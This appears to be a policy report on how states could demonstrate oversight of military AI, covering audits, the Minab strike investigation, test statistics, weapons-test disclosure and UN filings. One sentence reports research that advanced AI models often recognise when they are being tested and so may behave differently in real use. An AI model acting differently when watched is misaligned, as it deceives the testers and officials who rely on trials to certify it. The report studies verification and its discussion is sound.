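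DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s…* (2024) found that a directive setting out the responsibilities of the Pentagon's AI office was still a draft two years after the deputy defence secretary's deadline of 1 June 2022. Officials told the inspectors that the lack of a directive had caused confusion about who was responsible for what. They blamed the delay on the amount of coordination needed and a shortage of staff.

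The AI office neither agreed nor disagreed with the inspectors' recommendations. It sent them a newly approved plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy, so the inspectors closed the recommendation about the plan and left the one about the directive open. The June 2026 memo lists this evaluation as one of five whose open recommendations the inspectors planned to check, so the directive was apparently still unfinished four years after its deadline.

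Another inspector general audit, reported by MeriTalk, found that the AI office had not put in place several required controls on data entering Advana, a platform that collects data from 437 Pentagon systems.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined purchases at several agencies and found that the Pentagon did not systematically collect lessons from buying AI, including lessons about testing requirements in contracts. The Pentagon agreed to change its policy. Unlike most agencies, it does not have to publish an inventory of its AI activities, but the auditors read a classified list of more than 200 of them to choose cases. A state could support a claim that its review body covers every system by letting an auditor compare a full list of systems with the body's records and publish only the number that had not been reviewed.

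The evaluation of Maven would probably interest foreign governments most. According to DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024), its objective was to assess how well the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven into its work and supplied it to the armed forces. The inspectors completed it on 10 February 2026, and DoD OIG (2026) states that no redacted version is available. The public entry for DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* shows one open recommendation, whose text is secret. The Minab strike came 18 days after the inspectors finished, and outsiders can't tell whether the inspectors had warned of anything relevant.

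As of early December 2026, no finished public audit devoted to military AI could be found outside the United States. Canada may be the closest to having one. Its intelligence watchdog, NSIRA, has begun a *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* and sent copies of the notice to the chief of the defence staff and the senior defence official. NSIRA also now has a permanent programme of short, independent technical reviews of the country's signals intelligence agency, described in its *Technical Assurance Review (TAR) of a Specific CSE Activity* (2026). Short reviews like these would suit software that changes every few months.

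An audit on a related subject shows what other countries' auditors could do. Australia's audit office found that most of the defence department's IT systems had not been accredited, according to Information Age's *Defence ICT failures uncovered in scathing report*. The department accepted all eight recommendations.

The Dutch auditors examined purchases for which the defence ministry (Ministerie van Defensie) had used an exemption from European procurement rules. They found too little written justification in the files and classed the legality of those purchases as uncertain. The ministry promised to add staff to address the shortcomings they had found and to hold high-level talks with them. An auditor could check exemptions from weapons review in the same way, by drawing a sample and publishing the share with no recorded reason.

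### Accident investigations and the Minab strike

Of these disclosures, accident investigations risk revealing the most about capabilities, because investigators have to explain what failed and why nobody noticed. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. Britain published the main findings of its inquiry the next year, including that Patriot's software used very broad criteria to recognise anti-radar missiles. Publishing that detail was good evidence that the investigation was honest, but it also gave an enemy a hint about what else Patriot might fire at.

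The Minab strike has produced much less official information. The Pentagon began an investigation in March 2026 and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed a related intelligence review. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings on 13 July. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

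Most public information about the investigation comes from Bloomberg, which cited officials involved in it. According to a summary by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), the investigators attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI. More than 150 people died, 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) also includes staff cuts among the reported causes.

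Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. Both accounts can be true, since an officer may approve a recommendation without examining it closely.

Palantir, which supplies the Maven software, says there is no evidence that it was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Neither statement can replace the investigation,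 because Palantir has a commercial interest in the findings and Amodei's reply suggests that a supplier may not know how the armed forces use its model.

The Pentagon could release some of its findings without releasing all of them:

| Finding | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|
| Who led the investigation, and whether they were outside the chain of command that ordered the strike | Almost nothing |
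| How many recommendations it made, and how many the Pentagon has carried out | Almost nothing |
| Whether an officer checked the target, and for how long | Roughly how fast American forces approve targets |
| How old the images were, and why nobody replaced them | Which kinds of site the database may have wrong |
| Why the software proposed the school | How to mislead the software |

Publishing the first two rows would reveal little at any time. After Bloomberg's article, confirming the general causes would also reveal little that rivals don't already suspect.

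Secrecy about capabilities therefore explains only part of the silence. Embarrassment may be another reason. According to Developpez.com's summary of Bloomberg's article, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, while President Trump publicly blamed Iran. Legal risk may be a third, because a UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

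The Pentagon has published damaging findings about itself before. After an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, the military released a redacted report within seven months that described both equipment failures on the aircraft and mistakes by its crew. A receiving state should therefore count the longer silence over Minab as evidence against the claim that the rules are followed in practice, though it is little evidence of whether the Pentagon's review bodies can refuse a weapon.

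A state that can't release any single investigation could still let an external auditor examine how its forces conduct them. For example, *Administration of Investigations in Defence* (2026), by Australia's audit office, ANAO, examined whether the defence department had suitable arrangements for investigations and had put them into practice.

### Why criticism is better evidence than praise

When a watchdog publicly criticises its own government, the opposition quotes the report and foreign rivals may quote it too. A government with sham oversight has little reason to put up with this, but it can publish praise without harming itself, so a favourable audit is weaker evidence of sound oversight than a critical one. If 70% of states with sound oversight and 60% of states with sham oversight would publish a favourable audit, seeing one raises confidence that a state's oversight is sound from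 50% to only 54%.

The likelihood ratio of 6 in the earlier example assumes that only 10% of states with sham oversight would release a critical watchdog report. If governments learn that foreign readers reward criticism, more of them will stage it. If 40% of states with sham oversight released such a report, the ratio would fall to 1.5, and the report would raise confidence that a state's oversight is real from 50% to only 60%.

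A receiving state can also check how the government treats its inspectors. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. In December 2025 the Pentagon inspector general's office still reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of planned airstrikes over the messaging app Signal, which is good evidence that it could still criticise the head of its own department. The dismissals may still make later inspectors more cautious. This would be hard to see in any single report, but a receiving state can look for it by comparing several years of reports, including the share that the office classifies in full.

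External auditors' work can shrink too. In March or April 2026 the Australian Senate asked the Australian National Audit Office to resume its annual review of major defence projects, according to a letter from the office (ANAO 2026). Because the review had appeared every year, its absence was easy to notice.

A narrow scope is harder to spot, but published objectives help. The 2024 evaluation of the Pentagon's AI office originally covered how the office bought and developed AI. The inspectors dropped that part when they found the basic policies were missing, and explained the change in the report. The Australian audit of defence IT left out Top Secret systems. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but a government could present either report as approval of work that nobody had examined.

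Findings may also be old by the time they are published. Globes' *State Comptroller slams gov't for Israel's AI lag* reports that an audit of Israel's national AI effort took seven months and was released eight months later. A targeting model could have had several updates in that time. The date the auditors finished their fieldwork therefore matters more than the publication date.

A staged report would probably criticise things that nobody minds fixing, such as missing training certificates, and the ministry would promptly accept every finding. The Australian case shows that agreement alone is not suspicious, but real audits often cause friction. Israel's military complained that the comptroller's way of investigating the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 denied it basic due process, according to Globes' *State Comptroller slams gov't for war failings on civilian matters* (2025).

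A government may also ignore a genuine audit. In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's testing policies mostly fell short of good practice on its main procurement routes. In a letter published in August 2026, members of Congress wrote that the department had addressed none of GAO's 13 recommendations (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also complained that the test office's annual reports had disappeared from its website. The signatories oppose Hegseth's cuts, but GAO tracks its recommendations publicly, so a foreign government can check how many the department has addressed.

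Ignored recommendations suggest that the auditor is independent but that the ministry does not act on criticism. A state receiving the reports should record these as two separate findings. The best evidence that a ministry does act on criticism is a correction it would rather have avoided, such as keeping a weapon out of service until inspectors had verified the repair.

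## Releasing summaries of test results

Auditors can reveal that a ministry tested its weapons carelessly, but they rarely publish how the weapons performed. A government that wants to show its systems met their standard may have to release some information about the results. This is hard to do without revealing capabilities, because the main purpose of test and evaluation is to find a weapon's weaknesses.

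### How armed forces test an AI system

GAO's December 2025 audit of test policy describes three kinds of testing at the Pentagon. Contractors and government engineers carry out developmental testing to improve a design before production starts. Government testers then carry out operational testing before full-rate production to establish whether the system works in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does.

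For a drone that recognises military vehicles, the work might go like this:

1. Engineers run the model on labelled images that they kept out of its training. They count how often it misses a military vehicle and how often it mistakes a civilian one for a target. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a list of recommendations on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, calls for data as close as possible to the conditions of use. Pictures of enemy vehicles may be scarce, so engineers often add synthetic ones.
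2. The model flies simulated missions. These are only as good as the simulated enemy, and good ones are rare. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's operational test office, recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated.
3. The drone flies over a test range, in different weather and with its radio link cut. Engineers fix what fails and repeat the trials.
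4. Soldiers use the drone on practice missions, while testers check whether they notice its mistakes in time to stop an attack.
5. An opposing team tries to defeat the drone with decoys, netting and jamming, and changes its methods when one of them works.
6. Testers repeat some of this after each update, and before the drone goes to a new environment.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components. In *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) notes that a model that is almost perfect on clean images may do badly on a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. He therefore wants testers to build a library of thousands of ambiguous cases, and red teams to try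 to fool military AI into breaking the law of armed conflict. His employer, Scale AI, develops AI evaluations and so has an interest in more testing, but the advice seems sound.

Software that proposes plans needs different tests, because there is often no single right answer. Testers give it invented scenarios and grade its recommendations. Callahan describes a project by Scale AI and CSIS in which language models were more likely to recommend escalation for the United States or Britain than for China, Russia or India. If a state published such a result for its own planning software, rivals would learn whether the software might tend to recommend escalation to its officers in a crisis.

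A DOT&E report assesses whether a weapon is effective, meaning that it can complete its missions, and whether it is suitable, which depends on reliability, safety and training. It also covers how well the weapon survives attack and how lethal it is, recommends repairs, and assesses whether the testing was adequate. The assessment of the testing is the most useful part for a foreign government because it concerns the testers' work and reveals little about the weapon.

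### The Pentagon's yearly public report

DOT&E must report to Congress every year. If the report is classified or controlled, the law also requires a version that is neither, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren. The latest edition, dated March 2026, gives these totals for fiscal year 2025:

| Question | Systems judged | Yes | Partly | No | Share of "yes" in 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
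| Was the testing adequate? | 26 | 16 | 6 | 4 | Similar |
| Was the system effective? | 11 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 53% |
| Was it suitable? | 13 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 48% |
| Could it survive attack? | 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 30% |

These figures are good evidence that American testers can report bad news, but much weaker evidence that American weapons are getting worse. If the true share of effective systems were still 53%, a year with four or fewer effective systems out of 11 would happen about one time in five. The office also lacked enough data for a full judgement in 10 of its 28 evaluations.

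DOT&E gives several reasons why tests fell short. Some systems entered early service before any operational testing, and some were tested in a different version from the one troops received. A certifying state could publish the same kind of list, since it describes failures of oversight without identifying the weapons affected.

The report is less helpful on AI. Its executive summary does not separate systems that use AI from the rest, and the introduction and the chapter on resources mostly discuss what testers still need, such as more staff who understand software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI systems. Bertuca (2025) reports in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that the previous edition had already warned that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against technologies such as AI.

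The table of contents lists several drones but has no entry named for Maven or for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Air Force's planned uncrewed fighters, though a broader entry could mention them. The table also lists no chapter corresponding to the previous edition's *Strategy Implementation Plan*, which described DOT&E's progress on better test methods.

### How the public version shrank

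The office has also moved material out of public view. In the edition for 2021 it created a version marked "controlled unclassified information", for Congress and Pentagon staff only. Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs' performance, flaws* (2022) counts 22 programmes that lost details from the public text. The armed services decided what counted as controlled, so the organisations that wanted the weapons could hide the testers' criticism of them. However, the public text did mark where details were missing, which is how journalists could count the programmes. The Pentagon later abandoned the controlled version after a public backlash, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*

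On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. A month later, Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that readers needed a Pentagon access card to open the reports.

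The Pentagon's reason is plausible for future reports but weak for the old ones, which any rival had years to copy. POGO found that on 17 August the files were still on the same website, available to anyone who knew their addresses, and published links to them. It also points out that a separate law requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress online. The removal is therefore stronger evidence against American openness than it would be in a country with no such law, but it is not evidence that the testing got worse.

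The Pentagon had done something similar after the attacks of September 2001, when it kept one of the office's reports off its public website. Tom Christie, a former director of the test office who wanted the reports back online, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Journalists could still get a printed copy, which suggests that the policy did more to spare the Pentagon embarrassment than to keep secrets.

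### Four levels of release

A state can choose how much to release about each test:

| Release | Example for the drone | Assurance | What an opponent could exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test took place | "An independent unit completed 300 trials in May" | Low | Roughly when the drone will enter service |
| Pass or fail against a published standard | "It passed the standard for recognising civilian vehicles" | Moderate, if some systems fail | The minimum performance to expect |
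| A score within a band | "It mistook between 0.5% and 2% of civilian vehicles for targets" | Moderate to high | How much each update improved the drone |
| Results by condition | "It mistook 0.1% in daylight and 10% in smoke" | High | When and where to fight it |

Most of these levels appear in the 2021 edition, as quoted by Breaking Defense. The Army had tested software that helps officers manage electronic warfare, but the public version revealed only that the test had happened, not how well the software worked. This is weak evidence, though it is somewhat stronger if the state names the unit that ran the trials and says how many there were.

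Announcing a test also reveals that the system exists, but its existence is often already public. For example, Eisner's article on Pentagon AI projects includes images of work on target recognition and on defeating camouflage.

A public summary rated upgrades to the Air Operations Center "operationally effective and suitable" but withheld the details. A pass like this is useful only if the state also discloses the pass mark and how many systems failed. If the state keeps announcing passes against different marks, it may eventually reveal the score itself. A failure is more informative than a pass, both to the receiving state and to an enemy. The public entry on the KC-46 refuelling aircraft said that it "needs to overcome several challenges to meet some of its survivability requirements". An enemy would learn from this that the aircraft was vulnerable, but not which weapon to use against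 it.

DOT&E's three grades (effective, partially effective and not effective) are coarse bands. Numerical bands would show whether a system passed easily or barely. They have to be wide enough that a small improvement does not move a system into the next band, or rivals could track the effect of each update.

Results by condition give the most assurance because readers can see whether the testers tried difficult conditions and can compare the results with later accidents. But an enemy can also learn from them which conditions to exploit. The entry on the MH-139 helicopter warned that restrictions in its flight manual could affect "takeoffs in crosswinds, near obstacles, in degraded visual environments, and austere landings". The latest edition reported that the United States had received no combat-capable F-35 fighters with a major upgrade during fiscal year 2025, according to The Aviationist's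 *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026). That information is useful both to Congress and to anyone planning against the aircraft.

A state can release different results from the same test in different amounts of detail. If the test is of a drone that attacks tanks, foreign governments mostly want to know how often it would attack something it shouldn't, while an enemy mostly wants to know how often it misses a tank. The state could therefore publish a range for how often the drone mistakes civilian vehicles for targets, but report only that it passed the test for recognizing tanks. Some danger remains, because an enemy that learns the drone almost never attacks civilian trucks has a reason to disguise its military vehicles as trucks, which would also put civilians at risk.

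Totals across many systems are probably the best compromise. A summary such as "Of 11 systems, four were effective, four were partly effective and three were not" shows that the testers are willing to criticise, without telling an enemy which systems did badly.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the state reports that the drone completed 300 trials without once mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target. This doesn't prove that the drone never makes the mistake. If it made the mistake in 1% of cases, the chance of 300 clean trials would be

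0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. This means that a drone with a failure rate of 1% or more would produce a record this good no more than about one time in 20.

For any number of clean trials n, the limit is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

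When n is large, p is roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% limit may not be very reassuring. If a fleet of drones examined 10,000 civilian vehicles during a war, it could mistake up to 100 of them for targets. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take ten times as many trials, which would be expensive with real aircraft.

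If a ministry reports one failure in 300 trials instead of none, the upper limit on the failure rate rises only from 1.0% to about 1.6%. Reporting the failure also makes the record more believable, because a government that was inventing its results would probably have left it out.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 "trials" are video frames of the same ten trucks, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and ten trials without a failure only put the failure rate below 26%. A state should therefore say how many different vehicles, places and days the trials covered.

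### How easy conditions make the figure empty

The 1% limit also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose the drone mistakes 0.1% of civilian vehicles for targets in clear daylight and 10% in smoke. If testers run all 300 trials in clear daylight, the drone has a 74% chance of making no mistakes, in which case the state can truthfully announce 300 trials without a failure.

In the war that follows, 40% of the vehicles the drone sees are in smoke. Its failure rate is

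0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 10% ≈ 4%

This is four times the limit readers would have inferred from the announcement. If the trials had included smoke in the same proportion, the chance of a clean record would have been about four in a million.

Testing more conditions requires more trials. If testers divide 300 trials without a failure equally among six conditions, each condition gets 50, which is only enough to show that its failure rate is below about 6%. Showing that each of the six rates is below 1% would take 1,800 such trials. A state that reports only the combined figure hides the weaker evidence for each condition, perhaps unintentionally.

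A ministry can also choose favourable results after the trials. It could stop testing as soon as it had a good run, or discard failures by blaming them on the test range. Simulation makes it easy to repeat trials until the results are good. A drone that fails 1.5% of the time has only a 1% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, but if engineers simulate that series 100 times, there is a 66% chance that at least one series will have no failures.

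Publishing the test plan beforehand limits these tricks. The plan should give the number of trials, the mix of conditions, the software version, the pass mark, what counts as a failure and when testers may discard a trial. After testing, the state reports every trial in the plan, including the discarded ones. Readers can then see whether the ministry changed anything after results started to come in.

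A state could still publish a test plan with only easy conditions, but foreign experts would at least have a chance to object before the trials. To avoid showing an enemy which conditions nobody tested, the state could publish only broad categories, such as "weather" and "deception", and have an independent test office approve the details.

The United States already has an office that reviews military test plans, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E approved 87 test plans and refused one because there were too few resources to check the simulations. It often approved plans with conditions, for example because they did not sufficiently cover arctic or tropical environments. A state that published the number of plans its testers had refused or changed would show that someone was checking whether tests were too easy, without revealing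 which weapons had gaps in their test plans.

### Updates and tests that models recognise

If engineers retrain the drone's model in June, the 300 trials from May are only indirect evidence about the new version. An update meant to improve recognition in snow may make it worse in rain. Strictly, the testers would have to start again, but in practice they may rerun the simulations and repeat only part of the live trials. Sixty new trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 5%.

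Systems that keep learning in service are harder still. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* warns that such a system may end up operating in a state nobody has tested. It also recommends new tests before a system moves to a different operational environment, even if the software is the same.

Besides giving the date and software version of each result, the state could report how many of the year's updates testers had examined before troops received them. A figure such as "9 of 10" reveals little about the weapon, and it lets the receiving state ask why one update was not examined beforehand.

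Research in 2026 found that advanced AI models often recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a trial may not carry over to real operations.

### Whether there is a standard to pass

A passing test result is stronger evidence if the standard is public and binding. The Department of Defense has published some guidance, including its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). In its *Executive Summary* for fiscal year 2024, DOT&E said it expected to publish a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems by early fiscal year 2025. According to Bertuca, several new testing manuals were out by January 2025.

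NSPM-11, a memorandum President Trump signed in June 2026, orders standard test methods for AI across national security agencies. The defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit them. The methods go to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director for review "prior to publication, where appropriate", which leaves open whether the public will ever see them. As of early December 2026 there was no sign of a published version.

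If the United States keeps its test methods secret, it can say that a system passed, but other governments won't know how demanding the tests were. It could still publish part of the methods. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* suggests that states release their criteria for deciding how rigorously to test safety-critical parts, and explain how they rate the severity of possible accidents. Neither disclosure would reveal to an enemy how a particular weapon had performed.

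The wider test policies are also due to change. GAO compared them in 2025 with four practices that successful companies use:

- involving testers early
- testing in repeated cycles
- using detailed digital models of the product
- collecting feedback from users throughout

The policies for urgent purchases and for software included some of these practices, but the policies for the two procurement routes that account for most weapons spending mostly did not. The auditors also read test strategies and other documents from eight weapon programmes and found that these did not reflect the practices either. The auditors focused on policies because guidance is generally optional. The distinction matters for a certification too, since a guidebook may describe good tests that nobody has to carry out.

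GAO was mainly concerned with how quickly the Pentagon can develop weapons that work, so its findings are only indirect evidence about safety. But two of the practices, involving testers early and involving operators, matter a good deal for military AI. Testers who join late may find that the contract gives them no access to the model or its data, and operators are often the first to notice that software behaves strangely.

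The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The rejected recommendation was that the Navy require its testers to arrange continuing feedback from users. The Navy planned instead to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to meetings. In March 2026 GAO still listed all 13 as open, with most of the promised revisions due between the end of 2026 and January 2028. In a November 2025 memorandum, the defence secretary ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline its requirements. A foreign government that receives an American test summary over the next year or so should therefore ask which edition of the policy the testers followed.

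## Filing national statements with the United Nations

Governments publish directives, audits and test summaries mainly for domestic readers, but they address statements filed with the United Nations to other governments. The UN has recently asked for two such statements on military AI.

In resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the UN General Assembly first asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on these weapons. The UN's disarmament office wrote to every government on 1 February 2024, and the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) annexes the replies received by 25 May. In December 2024, the Assembly used resolution 79/239 to ask about military AI other than autonomous weapons, which includes the targeting software that weapons directives often leave out. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025)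 contains the replies received by 11 April 2025.

### Who replied

The 2024 annex contains replies from 43 individual states (counting Palestine, an observer), two joint statements and a reply from the European Union. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the United Nations Secretary-General pursuant to Resolution 78/241* (2024) counts 58 submissions, including those from regional organisations and documents from international conferences. Human Rights Watch (2024) says these 58 came from more than 73 countries. However, a joint statement by 22 governments does not describe any single country's oversight.

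The 2025 annex contains replies from only 31 states, about one UN member in six, and the European Union. The United States, Canada, Australia and Sweden replied individually in 2024 but are missing from the 2025 annex. Iran and Ukraine appear only in 2025. Turkey, which exports armed drones, and North Korea are in neither annex. Late replies are posted online separately, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page run by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), so a receiving state should check there before concluding that a government did not reply.

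Even when a government did not file a statement, its silence is weak evidence, because most governments did not reply. In 2024 Sweden gave one of the fullest accounts of its weapons reviews, but it is absent from the 2025 annex. The United States may be absent because the deadline fell less than three months after a change of president.

### Positions and practices

These filings are evidence of oversight only where they describe what the state itself has or does. Elsewhere they contain positions on what the law should be or what all states ought to do.

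The table shows how far ten states' printed replies, with both years combined, addressed the five claims about rules, review bodies, refusals, tests and use. "Has" means the state described an arrangement of its own, even in a single clause. "Should" means it mentioned only what ought to happen. A dash means it did not address the point.

| State | Rule | Review body | Refusal power | Test duty | Rules followed in use | Short quotation |
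|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2024 only) | Has | – | – | – | Should | "has issued a policy directive on Autonomy in Weapons Systems" |
| United Kingdom | Has | Should | – | Should | Has | "provides clear direction to the teams within the Ministry of Defence" |
| Russia | Has | Should | – | Should | Has | "a concept paper of the Armed Forces" |
| China | Should | – | – | Should | Should | "promote the establishment of a testing and assessment system" |
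| India | Has (in draft) | Should | – | – | Should | "developing a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI" |
| Israel | Should | Should | – | – | Should | "States should take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" |
| Sweden (2024 only) | Has | Has | Has | Has | Should | "a decision that approves or rejects the weapons system" |
| Singapore | Has | – | – | Has | Has | "tested and assured to a level appropriate for their intended use" |
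| Moldova (2024 only) | Has | Should | – | – | Should | "Minister of Defence Decision No. 275/2006" |
| Honduras (2024 only) | Should | – | – | – | Has | "training personnel and adapting to new opportunities" |

Of the 50 cells, 15 contain a practice, 17 contain only a position and 18 contain nothing. When these states addressed a claim, they described their own practice 47% of the time. This figure overstates the attention the filings give to practice, because one clause counts as much as a page and most of the text is about what the law should be. The sample also isn't random. Without Sweden, the share falls to 41%.

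Seven of the ten states named a rule, although India's was unfinished. Only Sweden named its review body, the Delegation for International Humanitarian Law Monitoring of Arms Projects. Swedish defence authorities must report every proposed weapons project to the delegation "without delay", and the delegation can ask for more tests, demand changes or reject the weapon. Even Sweden did not say how many weapons it had rejected.

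The four entries under "rules followed in use" are the weakest in the table. Russia wrote that its armed forces "adhere strictly" to humanitarian law, and Britain wrote that its forces have "robust practices and processes in place". A government with sham oversight would write the same thing, so these sentences have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

Britain also told the UN that it "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems". Another government could hardly prove this false, because Britain defines such systems as ones that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility, and Britain itself decides what involvement is appropriate.

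Moldova's reply is easier to check because it gives the number and year (2006) of the ministerial decision on how its commanders should apply the law of war. The decision isn't about AI, but a foreign lawyer could request a copy by number.

The short American reply cited Directive 3000.09 but did not mention the directive's senior review or testing duties. The United States also sent a longer version, which the UN posted online. Because short filings can leave out such details, a receiving state should read the longer version where one exists.

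The submissions contain little about practice partly because the UN asked for "views" and never asked who reviews a state's weapons. Campaigners and journalists then read the replies as votes on a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* cites a count by Stop Killer Robots in which 47 of the 58 submissions supported some prohibition or regulation. It lists China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom among the countries that opposed a treaty or were undecided. A diplomat who expects this reading will naturally use the available space to discuss the treaty.

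### Working papers and the 2026 Review Conference

States can describe their practice at greater length in working papers for the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as Australia did in a 2018 paper on its weapons reviews. Britain's reply to the Secretary-General cites its own papers of 2018 and 2020, which explain how people control a system at each stage of its life. Many other papers propose rules. In 2023, for instance, the United States and six allies submitted draft articles that set out precautions for developing and using autonomous weapons, but the proposal doesn't show that its sponsors take those precautions.

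In 2019 Argentina circulated a questionnaire to the group on how states review new weapons. Exchanging such information has unusually wide support. India's 2024 reply quotes the group's 2023 agreed conclusion, which encourages states to share good practice on weapons reviews voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. Russia told the Secretary-General that it would be "futile" to develop a universal mandatory mechanism for the reviews and that Article 36 does not require states to publish their results, but it did not object to a voluntary exchange. New Zealand made the same legal point as a complaint, writing that there are "no common standards and no requirements to share results".

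States did not agree to start negotiating a new protocol at the convention's Review Conference in November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Russia delayed the opening in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By the conference's midpoint, 98 states supported a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On 20 November the conference decided that the expert group should continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding.

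A treaty requiring states to report on oversight is therefore unlikely before 2028, and filings will remain voluntary. The General Assembly offers a second forum. It agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI during 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin).

### What a filing adds to a published directive

A UN filing has a fixed date, and the government that sent it cannot quietly withdraw it, whereas a ministry can remove a directive from its website or leave an outdated one there. The filing is also a statement to other states, so a government that later contradicts it has misled them as well as its own public. In rare cases, such a statement can create a legal obligation. The International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France had bound itself by publicly announcing an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests.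 Most filings on military AI contain no such clear promise.

Filings also let readers compare countries and see how one country's statements change over time. Twenty-four states replied individually in both 2024 and 2025. Russia named no military document of its own in 2024, but in 2025 it disclosed that its armed forces had adopted a concept paper on AI-based weapons in 2022. Britain's second reply cited the binding publication that its defence ministry had issued since the first.

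Comparison can also reveal discrepancies. India wrote in April 2025 that it was "developing" its framework for trustworthy AI, but its armed forces had announced that framework in 2024. They may have announced a first version and still been revising it. An Indian official could clarify this in a sentence, but the UN procedure includes no opportunity to ask.

Filing these statements carries almost no risk of revealing secrets, since diplomats write them for publication, but mistakes can still happen. Honduras mentioned in passing that it "has basic autonomous weapons systems". This may be an error in drafting or in translation from the Spanish. If the statement is true, Honduras revealed a capability while giving almost no evidence of oversight, since it named neither a rule nor a reviewer.

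The UN office reproduces the filings it receives, and nobody checks them. In its summaries, the office attributes most points to "several States" without naming them, so a receiving state has to read the annexes to learn what each government said. One government may write a page about its procedures, while another writes a page about the history of the negotiations.

### A one-page form

A common form would make the replies easier to compare and the gaps easier to see. It could fit on one page:

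| Entry | What the state writes |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Its definition of a covered system, and whether this includes software that proposes targets |
| 2. Rules | The title and date of each rule, whether it is in force today, and whether any secret provision makes exceptions to it |
| 3. Review body | The name of the office, and who can appoint and dismiss its head |
| 4. Coverage | How many systems the rules cover, and how many of these the office has reviewed or officials have exempted |
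| 5. Refusals | How many systems the office refused or sent back in the past three years, how many waivers are in force, and who can overrule the office |
| 6. Testing | Who sets the pass mark, and what share of updates testers examined before troops received them |
| 7. Use | How many incidents investigators examined, and how many of the resulting corrections are complete |
| 8. Outside check | Who outside the ministry compared these answers with the records, and when |
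| 9. Signature | The date, the responsible official, any changes since the last form, and a contact for questions |

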